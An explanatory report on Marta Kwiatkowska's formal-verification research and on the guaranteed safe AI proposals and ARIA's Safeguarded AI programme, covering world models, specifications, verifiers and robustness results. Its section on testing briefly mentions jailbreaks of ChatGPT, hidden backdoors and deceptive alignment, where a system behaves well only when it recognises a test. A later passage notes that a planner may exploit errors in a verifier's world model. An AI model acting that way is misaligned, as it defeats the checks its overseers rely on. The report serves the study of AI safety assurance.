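# Marta Kwiatkowska's verification research and the proposals for guaranteed safe AI

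## The Oxford group and the proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Marta Kwiatkowska is a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. Her research group and its regular co-authors (together called "the group" below) develop methods of formal verification, which means proving by algorithm that a system behaves as its designers require. The group started with systems that involve chance, such as communication protocols, and by 2017 was also working on neural networks.

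Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, to a family of proposals for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Three components produce the guarantee: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of what is acceptable; and a verifier, an algorithm that proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The best-funded attempt to build these components is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

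The proposals depend on the kind of mathematics that the Oxford group has worked on for two decades. But they draw mostly on other researchers' work, and they concern AI systems far more capable than the ones the group verifies.

### From protocols to neural networks

Formal verification needs a model, a property and a proof. The model is a mathematical abstraction of the system. The property is a precise claim about the model, such as that every request eventually receives a reply, and is usually written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. An algorithm either proves that the property holds in every behaviour the model allows or finds a behaviour that violates it. This covers more than testing, which checks only the runs that somebody tries. However, the proof is about the model, so an engineer still has to judge whether the model resembles the real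 system.

When a system involves chance, verifying it usually means calculating a probability rather than answering yes or no. Suppose a radio link loses one message in ten, independently each time, and the sender tries up to three times. All three attempts fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the message arrives with probability 0.999, which meets a requirement of "at least 0.99". Probabilistic model checking does this kind of calculation for models far too large to work through by hand. Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker built PRISM, a widely used tool for this, first at the University of Birmingham and later at Oxford. PRISM also handles Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which an agent chooses actions and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. For an MDP, PRISM computes the highest or lowest probability of an outcome across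 all possible ways of choosing actions.

In *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, a talk at the CWI research institute in Amsterdam, Kwiatkowska (2025) described applications that included debugging and verifying protocols, predicting how DNA folds, and synthesising controllers. A synthesis algorithm constructs a policy (a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action) from the specification, so that it is correct from the start, whereas verification checks a finished policy.

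Neural networks did not suit PRISM and similar tools, which work on models with explicit states and transitions. A trained network is a function of perhaps thousands of inputs, with weights that nobody chose by hand. It can also be unstable. One of Kwiatkowska's slides, from work that Matthew Wicker and others in the group published in 2018, shows a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a change to one pixel. She dates much of the progress on proofs for networks from 2017, when she gave a keynote on the subject at the Computer Aided Verification conference, and lists the group's tool, DLV, alongside several from elsewhere. The basic property is local robustness, which holds for a classifier f at an input x if f(y) = f(x) for every input y in a given region η around x. A proof of local robustness rules out every adversarial change within η, including those that no tester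 would think of.

The group then returned to probability. From 2019 it published guarantees for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution inferred from data, so the guarantees account for the network's uncertainty in its predictions. It next studied controllers, for which checking a single prediction is not enough because each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. In one line of work, the group models the environment with a Bayesian neural network learned from data and bounds the probability that a controller reaches its goal while avoiding obstacles. In another, it models a game between a vehicle that perceives its surroundings through a neural network and a fully informed pedestrian who plays against it, and an algorithm looks for the driving strategy that makes a crash least likely. Recent work extends to the training of language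 models. A 2025 paper by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues is about people who misreport their preferences to steer a model that learns from human feedback.

The work on controllers comes closest to GS AI. A robustness proof relates a network's inputs to its outputs, but the claim that a vehicle will not hit anybody is about outcomes, so proving it requires some model of the road.

### The case against relying on tests

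Companies currently check their most advanced models mainly by testing, including red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing finds real faults, but they object to concluding that a model is safe because testing found none. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. A malicious developer could even plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

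In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, Dalrymple (2024) made the same point more formally. An evaluation estimates how often a model gives unsafe answers to a finite set Q of questions. But users can write prompts outside Q or call the model repeatedly from within larger programs, and the space of such uses grows exponentially. He wanted a probabilistic bound that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

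Tests can still provide estimates of failure rates. Dalrymple and colleagues grant that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, for example if other drivers behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. The assumption of stable conditions is even less reliable for an advanced AI system, partly because using the system creates new situations and partly because it might recognise a test and behave well only there, which is known as deceptive alignment.

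The paper also draws a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the paper credits later theory with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The figures are suggestive, but they do not separate the effect of theory from that of better materials and inspection. The argument about changing conditions is stronger, because more testing of the same kind does not solve that problem. But it does not show that a proof would do better in practice, since a proof that relies on a world model without the aggressive drivers would fail in the same way as the million-mile test.

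### The definition

That worry shapes Definition 3.1 of the 2024 paper, which defines a GS AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier, under three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a formal proof, a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that an estimate converges to the right value. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

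The definition doesn't restrict how developers make the AI system, and Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to check the system's individual outputs instead of the system itself. They also grade possible world models, specifications and verifiers on three scales. Neither they nor Kwiatkowska places the Oxford group's methods on those scales, so any such placement below is this report's interpretation.

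Appendix B of the paper restates the definition in symbols. Let A be the set of actions the AI system can take, S the set of states the world can be in, and O the set of observations the system can receive. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. A GS AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩.

- The policy π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) takes the whole history of observations and actions, ending with the latest observation, and returns a distribution over the next action. It works from observations because the system may not know the true state.
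- The world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action, and returns a set of distributions over what the system observes next and which state follows.
- The specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] gives a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, where Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models.
- The verifier V : Π × M → P([0, 1]) is an algorithm that computes or estimates ψ(π, m). It returns a set of possible values, such as an interval, since the exact score may be out of reach.

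The tuple qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, for instance the scores from 0.99 upwards.

Where an ordinary MDP has a single distribution, m returns a set of them. A single distribution is enough when the probabilities are known, but often they are not, and choosing specific values then assumes information that nobody has. Economists and decision theorists use the term Knightian uncertainty for uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned.

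For example, a robot has to cross a wet floor ten times. The engineers know that the chance of a slip is between 1% and 5% per crossing, but have no reason to prefer any value in that range. Their world model therefore returns every distribution with a slip chance in that range. The score ψ is the lowest probability, over all these distributions, that the robot completes ten crossings without slipping. The worst case is a 5% slip chance, which gives a score of 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. A verifier that proves the score is at least 0.59 returns the interval from 0.59 to 1, and if the operator requires 0.9, the robot does not cross. If the engineers had assumed a 1% slip chance, the score would have been just above 0.90 and the robot would have passed. Using the full range accounts for the engineers' uncertainty but gives a more pessimistic answer.

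In the appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues let V take a running time t as well, because some algorithms never finish but keep improving an estimate. They require V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′. Read literally, this means the set of candidate values can grow over time but never shrink. They describe the estimates as increasingly accurate, so they presumably meant the reverse inclusion.

### Provably safe systems

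The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, brings together several earlier agendas. One of the most ambitious is Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). An attack on the hardware can still compromise verified software, so they want proofs that extend down to the physics. Their scheme starts with simple "provably compliant" components, such as sensors, memory and microprocessors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems, and verifying a system would include verifying every component. Ordinary programs would replace neural networks, at least in key modules, and AI tools would write these programs from scratch or extract them from a trained network. The complete scheme would take an immense amount of computation. Some parts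 of it look achievable much sooner, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

### ARIA's programme and its changes

Dalrymple could try such ideas as a programme director at ARIA, which funds research too speculative for most other bodies. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis centres on the gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only after verification. Existing frontier models would help build it. Some would work with human experts on an auditable model of the task and its surroundings. Others would search for proofs and attach to each a certificate that lets a third party check the guarantee without repeating the search. A further training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

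Dalrymple divided the work into tooling (at first called scaffolding), machine learning and applications. He hoped to show by the end that a gatekeeper could beat existing practice in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. The plan was based on a theory about international politics. In his simplified game, rival AI developers find it rational to wait for guaranteed systems if these take less than about 15 years to arrive and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would. He put the prevailing perception at 30 years and 3%, and intended a successful programme to move it to 13 years and 6%. These numbers are inputs to his argument rather than measurements, but they help explain why a research funder cared so much about a scientific consensus.

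ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. According to the June 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, a preliminary phase paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, the agency cancelled the strand. Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, so he now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to think that he would probably pick no team, and a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

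The £18 million went to tooling, as Nora Ammann explained in May 2026 in version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann was by then the programme's director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Her second reason for a new thesis was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient. She wrote that AI agents produce software far faster than anybody can check it, and proposed an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of agents can produce formally verified work while people concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

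The first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components could withstand sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter, but the effort of writing proofs grew too quickly with the size of the system. Ammann expects AI to change that. By late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. ARIA had dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, such as power grids, but let the projects already under way finish.

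This moves ARIA's immediate focus away from the Oxford group's work. In 2024 ARIA wanted guarantees about a learned controller acting in an uncertain physical world, which Kwiatkowska's group studies on a small scale. The first applications of 2026 mostly concern the correctness of software and hardware, where other branches of formal verification have a longer record. The new thesis still includes neural controllers, but as a later goal.

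### The actual ties

Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford and the proponents of guaranteed safe AI have much in common, but there is little evidence that they work together closely. Their documented links are mainly a shared university and shared intellectual roots.

Alessandro Abate of Oxford is a contributing author of the 2024 paper. He is not a member of Kwiatkowska's group but has co-written papers with her. Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, lists an address in the same Oxford department. The paper's reference list (version 3, July 2024) contains nothing by Kwiatkowska, though it includes Hansson and Jonsson's 1994 article on PCTL, a temporal logic that PRISM uses. Little can be inferred from the omission, since Dalrymple and colleagues state that they cannot survey the verification of neural networks and refer readers to two overviews. Both versions of ARIA's thesis also omit her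 work, although Dalrymple lists Markov chains and MDPs among the modelling languages he wanted to unify, and Ammann recommends a paper by Abate.

The funding shows a similar pattern. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of theory teams covers 22 projects. Abate leads one and is on the team of another, and Nobuko Yoshida and Sam Staton, also at Oxford, each lead one. Kwiatkowska is not on the list, but she could be linked to another part of the programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that the university's researchers would also lead two of the nine applications projects. In her May 2025 talk, however, Kwiatkowska thanked the European Research Council, a UK project on AI in financial services, the European network ELSA and a UK research hub on the mathematics of intelligence, but did not name ARIA as a funder. She did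 not mention GS AI in the talk, and a non-exhaustive web search found no statement by her about it.

### Different aims

Dalrymple and colleagues include systems more intelligent than people in the AI safety problem, and they take seriously the argument that such systems could end human control or human life. Their examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Kwiatkowska starts from high-stakes decisions by systems that exist or nearly do. She mentions traffic signs, medical images, parking and pedestrians, and complains that the AI community looks mainly at performance. She concludes that people will probably need to stay involved in decisions, with AI as their assistant. Ammann, by contrast, hopes that guarantees will let AI work in areas that today need a person's oversight at every step, even if people still audit the specifications.

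The same difference affects how much safety depends on the proof. If a doctor reviews each diagnosis, a certificate that the classifier is stable under small changes to the image is useful even though it leaves most questions about the patient open. A gatekeeper that releases the actions of a system more intelligent than its operators has no such reviewer, so nothing protects against dangers that the world model or the specification leaves out.

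Neither Kwiatkowska nor Dalrymple and colleagues rely on verification alone. Kwiatkowska calls for integrated processes of validation and safety assurance, "not just (probabilistic) verification", and names scale as a major unsolved problem. Despite the word "guaranteed", Dalrymple and colleagues also want several layers of protection. They would monitor a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, and keep a trustworthy backup ready to take over, because some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, cannot simply be switched off.

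## World models: what the guarantees are relative to

Because a GS AI guarantee is only as good as its world model, Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if somebody managed to build it:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in the design of the AI system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
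- Level 2: a machine-learned model that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that scientists have made.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, even if machine learning helped to produce them.
- Level 4: models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics. A sound abstraction may leave out detail but never excludes anything that can happen.
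- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

One system can combine several levels, for instance with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, including epidemic simulators, at Level 4 or 5. This seems inconsistent with their own definitions, since nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from physics and such a simulator doesn't cover every possible world. A model that experts wrote and checked fits Level 3 better, so the group's hand-written models count as Level 3 below.

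### Hand-written models

PRISM's users write the model themselves, listing the states, the available actions and the probability of each outcome, so an expert can read and dispute every assumption. But an ordinary MDP needs exact probabilities, and engineers often know only the range a probability falls in.

Suppose a robot has to make two moves, and each fails with a probability known only to lie between 0.01 and 0.03. The chance of safe arrival is then at least 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.9409, and at most 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. Using the midpoint failure probability of 0.02 for both moves gives a chance of 0.9604.

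A range of probabilities can make the guarantee more pessimistic, as on the wet floor, and it can also change which plan is best. Suppose a one-move shortcut fails with a probability between 0 and 0.07. If we use the midpoint of each range, the shortcut is more likely to succeed than the two-move plan, at 0.965 against 0.9604. But its worst case is 0.93, against 0.9409 for the two moves, so a cautious planner takes the two moves. An MDP with ranges in place of exact probabilities is called an interval MDP, and it is a simple case of the set-valued world model in the GS AI definition.

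Stochastic games add other players who make their own choices. An algorithm looks for the strategy that gives the best result when the other players do their worst. This is useful for modelling people, because the modeller needs to know only what they might do, not how likely they are to do it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach, in which the world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier checks that the specification holds for all of them.

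They also concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand when an AI system deals directly with users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem.

### An environment learned from data

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, learned the world model instead of writing it. They trained a Bayesian neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action:

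x_k = f^w(x_{k−1}, u_{k−1}) + v_k

Here x is the state, u the action, v random noise and w the network's weights. The distribution of the weights given the data is called the posterior. Where data are scarce, the predictions of the plausible networks spread out.

The aim is to find the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that a controller reaches a goal region within N steps and stays in a safe region until then. The calculation works backwards from step N, where a state has value 1 if it is in the goal region and 0 otherwise. At each earlier step, a goal state has value 1, an unsafe state has value 0, and any other state has the average value of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a state at step 0 is the reach-avoid probability when starting from that state.

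Nobody can compute that average exactly for a Bayesian neural network, so Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound. They divide the state space into small boxes. For each box, they sample weights from the posterior, widen each sample into a small range of weights, and bound where the system could go from anywhere in the box. A sample counts only if all these possible next states have a bound above some threshold. The bound for the box is roughly the threshold multiplied by the posterior probability of the weights that count. The same procedure can choose actions by trying each one and keeping the one with the highest bound.

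In the benchmarks, a controller pushes a point mass across a plane towards a goal. The mass's state consists of two numbers for position and two for velocity. Layout V1 has one obstacle between start and goal, V2 adds two more, and Zigzag has five interleaved triangles. Wicker and colleagues compared a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning with one that their algorithm synthesised to maximise the bound.

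| Layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Share of states with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| V1 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| V2 | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
| V2 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

Synthesis raised the average bound by a factor of three to four and also improved success in simulation. But certifying 50 time steps for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units took six hours on 90 processor cores, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

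Wicker and colleagues describe the bounds as "valid w.r.t. a specific BNN posterior". They usually can't compute the true posterior, so they approximate it, and the bounds depend on the method they use. For the learned policy on V1, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave an average bound of 0.212, while variational inference, which is faster but tends to understate uncertainty, gave 0.399. The physical system was the same, but the more confident model produced the better certificate. After synthesis the difference almost disappeared, with bounds of 0.789 and 0.762.

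The model also draws new weights at every time step, which amounts to assuming that each step's error is independent of the last. A real modelling error may be constant, for example if a motor always pulls slightly to the left, and it can then build up over 50 steps instead of averaging out.

On the GS AI scale, this model is somewhere between Levels 1 and 2. It keeps a distribution over possible dynamics, as a Level 2 model does, but each candidate is a neural network that experts can't check against a textbook. It also averages the candidates into a single distribution for each state and action, whereas GS AI calls for a set of distributions when the probabilities are unknown. Certifying the policy under several posteriors and keeping the lowest bound would bring the method closer to that requirement.

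### Games in which an agent sees through a neural network

A self-driving car acts on the output of its perception software, usually a neural network, rather than on the true state of the road. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), Yan, Santos and colleagues include the trained network itself in the world model. They call the result a neuro-symbolic game because it combines neural perception with explicit states and rules.

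Their main example is a vehicle approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The network, which Yan and colleagues trained on a public video dataset, uses the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the vehicle to classify the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The state consists of those two positions, the network's latest classification and the vehicle's speed, which takes one of eleven values from 0 to 30 km/h. At each time step the vehicle accelerates or brakes at 3 m/s², or keeps its speed. The pedestrian either crosses or turns back, always at 4.5 m/s. The vehicle has access only to the classification and its own speed, and it receives a large negative reward for a crash.

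The pedestrian sees everything and tries to minimize the vehicle's reward. Real pedestrians don't behave like this, but a strategy that is safe against such an opponent is safe against any pedestrian with the same two options, so Yan and colleagues don't need a theory of how pedestrians think.

The positions are continuous, so there are infinitely many states. However, the type of network used divides the positions into finitely many regions, each with a single judgement, so the algorithm can work region by region. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the best reward the vehicle can guarantee, and both bounds remain valid if the user stops the algorithm early.

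Yan and colleagues found safe strategies in many cases. In one simulated crossing, the network recognised early that the pedestrian would cross, and the vehicle avoided a crash. From another starting point, the network recognised this much later, and they could not find a strategy that was always safe. They also studied a pursuit game in which the pursuer locates itself with a neural network. With a less accurate network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged its position and the evader exploited the errors. A model that assumed perfect perception would not have shown either problem.

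The bounds are harder to interpret than a crash probability. In one instance, after two hours of computing, the guaranteed reward was 620.54, compared with 666.67 for avoiding every crash. That instance used a discount factor of 0.7, so each step counts 70% as much as the one before. A crash ten steps (about three seconds) ahead therefore counts less than 3% as much as an immediate one. The computation is also slow, and in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2024) the group studied how to compute the strategy move by move during play.

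The environment model is Level 3 because Yan and colleagues wrote the equations of motion by hand. The neural network doesn't lower the level, because it is part of the vehicle and the model contains it exactly as trained. The model assumes that braking always works as planned. It also assumes that the network receives exact positions instead of camera images, so the model includes no errors in detecting the pedestrian. The worst case covers only what the model allows, so it excludes a pedestrian who stops halfway across.

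### A shield for robots in a crowd

Another way to handle unpredictable people is to keep comparing predictions with what they actually do. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in a planner for a robot among pedestrians. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent has to infer the state from imperfect observations. Here the robot is unsure of its own position.

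A neural network predicts where the pedestrians will be over the next few steps. The planner records how far the network's earlier predictions were from the pedestrians' actual positions and draws a circle around each new prediction. The radius is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − λ)⌉-th smallest of the last K errors. The parameter λ falls when a pedestrian is outside the circle, which tends to enlarge later circles, and rises slightly otherwise. This technique, called adaptive conformal prediction, does not require a theory of how pedestrians move.

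In an example with K = 30 and a permitted failure rate δ of 5%, the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors, 0.736 grid units. The robot must keep 2 units away from the pedestrian, so a position 5.75 units from the predicted point is acceptable because the spare 3.75 units exceed the radius. A shield checks every position the robot might be in and blocks actions that could break the rule. The planner then chooses the best of the remaining actions. Sheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded movements of up to hundreds of pedestrians.

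Sheng and colleagues guarantee that the long-run average probability of keeping a safe distance is at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, this allows the robot to be too close 5% of the time, and those moments could all fall in one crowded corridor. This is much weaker than guaranteeing a 95% chance of completing a journey without a violation. The guarantee also requires a correct model of the robot's own movements and exact knowledge of where the pedestrians are now. It assumes, too, that the pedestrians' paths come from an unknown distribution that does not depend on the robot. That assumption fails if people step aside for robots or learn to walk in front of them, much as the million-mile test fails when other drivers change their behaviour.

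### Can anyone model the open world?

All these models describe a few moving objects in a small space. The main objection to GS AI is that nobody can build a good enough model of the open world, where an advanced AI system would act. Nora Ammann replied to this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She named the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive.

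Dickson argued that proofs will only ever concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, he said, engineers proved that the Perseverance lander's software had no internal bugs, but not that the lander would land on Mars, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software from running. A model of the physical process would also need detailed data about its starting conditions. He thought guarantees would at best hold approximately and for short periods. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said some of the proposals need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

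Ammann agreed that no model matches the world perfectly, but argued that a model only has to be sound, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen, even if it also allows for things that can't. For example, a model can put a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For the same reason, it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Like the 2024 paper, she also relied on monitoring and a backup controller to catch errors in the model.

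Her example of a successful simplification was Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot still beat most human players. But she acknowledged that nobody had proved a limit on the simplification's error. The robot's success therefore doesn't show that engineers can make a sound model.

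It is hard for a world model to be both sound and informative. If the engineers in the two-move example allowed for any failure probability between 0.01 and 0.5, they would be more likely to be right, but they could guarantee only a 0.25 probability of safe arrival. One critic, quoted in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations with any real content are feasible. A commenter under the same post asked how anyone would produce such an approximation for human psychology. Yan and colleagues produce one for a pedestrian only by reducing human behaviour to two moves at one speed, and there is no comparable list of moves for a chatbot that might manipulate its users.

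The critic quoted in that discussion also thought that monitoring would be pointless with a real guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. Dickson, too, overstated what the proposals promise when he said that most of their advocates believed they could guarantee a failure rate of zero. As Martinez Suñe pointed out in reply, the 2024 paper allows specifications that tolerate some probability of harm.

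Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection and gave three answers. One is to include the model's unreliability in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification in the model over n steps. The policy then meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors.

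The formula is correct, but over many steps it gives a high bound only if ε is very small. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is about 0.37. Reaching 0.99 over the same period would require an ε of about 0.00001. Ammann suggested verifying shorter periods, and over ten steps an ε of 0.001 does give 0.99. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the bound is again about 0.37, unless monitoring catches the errors in between. Somebody also has to estimate ε, presumably by testing the model, which brings back some of the problems of testing. An AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find the cases where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured in ordinary use could be too low.

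Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such a system is possible, so is an accurate enough model of the world. The argument may hold for predictive models in general, but people also need to be able to audit the model they rely on, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the verifier might accept, not just the one working plan that an attacker needs.

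They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that tests avoid the problem, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions can be made accurate enough for a high-assurance guarantee. On present evidence, Dickson is right about the open world, and Ammann is right that simplified models can support useful guarantees where engineers can list what might happen.

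### What ARIA wants to model

ARIA's programme aims well beyond such settings. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann wants a common mathematical language for expressing and combining many kinds of model. It should allow systems with infinitely many states, continuous states and even states that no finite list of numbers can describe. It should also allow dynamics that are deterministic, random or left open, and handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Her examples include aircraft in flight, energy grids, drug supply chains, epidemics and the climate.

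The group's models have several of these features, but in separate frameworks. PRISM represents chance and open choices in models with explicit states. The Bayesian networks handle continuous states and uncertainty about the dynamics, but not a set of distributions. The neuro-symbolic games combine continuous states, a neural network, an opponent and the vehicle's probabilistic beliefs, so they are the closest to what Ammann describes. However, the benchmarks with continuous states mostly use only four continuous variables, and the group has no common language for combining different kinds of model. Of the systems on Ammann's list, robots working among people are the closest to what the group has studied.

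Ammann allows that verification of complex scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, because the causes at work are often uncertain.

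## Specifications: from stable classifications to acceptable outcomes

While a world model describes what may happen, a safety specification determines what is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale like the one for world models:

- Level 0: no specification.
- Level 1: a pool of human judges assesses the system from their general intuitions and preferences.
- Level 2: a specification in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets.
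- Level 3: hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to express in a formal language.
- Level 4: a specification in logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts in physical states.
- Level 5: a specification made of parts that AI writes and people audit.
- Level 6: hand-written specifications of comprehensive safety properties, which take great effort to formalise.
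- Level 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts.

They also distinguish input-output properties from input-outcome properties. A verifier can check an input-output property, such as local robustness, without a world model, but it needs one to check an input-outcome property, such as "the car hits nobody". Outcomes are sometimes easier to specify. For example, a collision can be defined by positions and sizes, while nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a pedestrian. Kwiatkowska's group has worked on both kinds of property, mostly at Level 3.

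### Stable decisions

Local robustness requires a network f to keep the same decision throughout a region η around an input. For an image x, the group usually defines the region by a distance:

η(x, k, d) = {y : ‖y − x‖ₖ ≤ d}

The choice of k determines what counts as a small change. With k = ∞, every value in the image may change by up to d. With k = 0, up to d values may change by any amount.

The example of the red traffic light that became green comes from Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska's 2017 paper, *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested the network that won the Nexar challenge, a competition to classify traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. The network had scored above 90% accuracy. Each image had 37,632 values, three for each pixel. After the one-pixel change, the network classified the light as green with 90% confidence. The altered image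 lies within η(x, 0, 3), so the network is not locally robust there.

Wicker and colleagues also started with a set of 1,000 images and set aside those that the network already classified as green. They got the network to classify all 500 remaining images as green by changing an average of 3.23 values per image, or about one pixel. They concede that such examples are somewhat artificial, since a real car would also use other sensors.

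Local robustness does not depend on the true colour of the light, so a network that answers "green" to every image is locally robust everywhere, for any k and d. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. Rain or a slight turn of the camera can alter thousands of pixel values while the light stays red, and the resulting images may lie far outside η. Kwiatkowska lists semantic methods, in place of pixel-based changes, among the field's remaining needs.

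### Constant or correct

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, compared two ways of bringing the right answer into the definition. Let c be the correct classification, h the learned one, D the distribution of inputs and B(x) the set of inputs within the adversary's reach from x. The two risks are:

- Constant in the ball: P over x ~ D that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x).
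- Exact in the ball: P over x ~ D that some z in B(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z).

Constant-in-the-ball risk compares the decision at an altered input z with the correct answer at the original input, while exact-in-the-ball risk compares it with the correct answer at z itself. The two differ when a small change alters the correct answer. For example, if the task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, flipping any bit changes the correct answer, so a perfect classifier has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 but a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the exact version, although it requires knowing the correct answer for altered inputs that nobody has labelled.

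Gourdeau and colleagues' main theorem is about learning from random labelled examples when the inputs are strings of n bits and the adversary can flip only one bit. The algorithm must achieve a low exact-in-the-ball risk with high probability, whatever the distribution D, and the number of examples may grow only polynomially with n and with the required accuracy and confidence. They proved that this is possible only for trivial classes, which contain either one function or two that disagree on every input, even if the algorithm has unlimited computing power.

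For example, suppose the correct answer is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. Every example then fits both rules, no matter how many examples there are. An ordinary learner can pick either rule and never make a mistake on natural inputs. But once the adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree, and any classifier must be wrong according to one of them. The classifier's risks under the two rules therefore add to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

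Traffic lights pose a similar problem. If the red lamp is at the top in every training image, the data do not determine whether the network should rely on colour or position.

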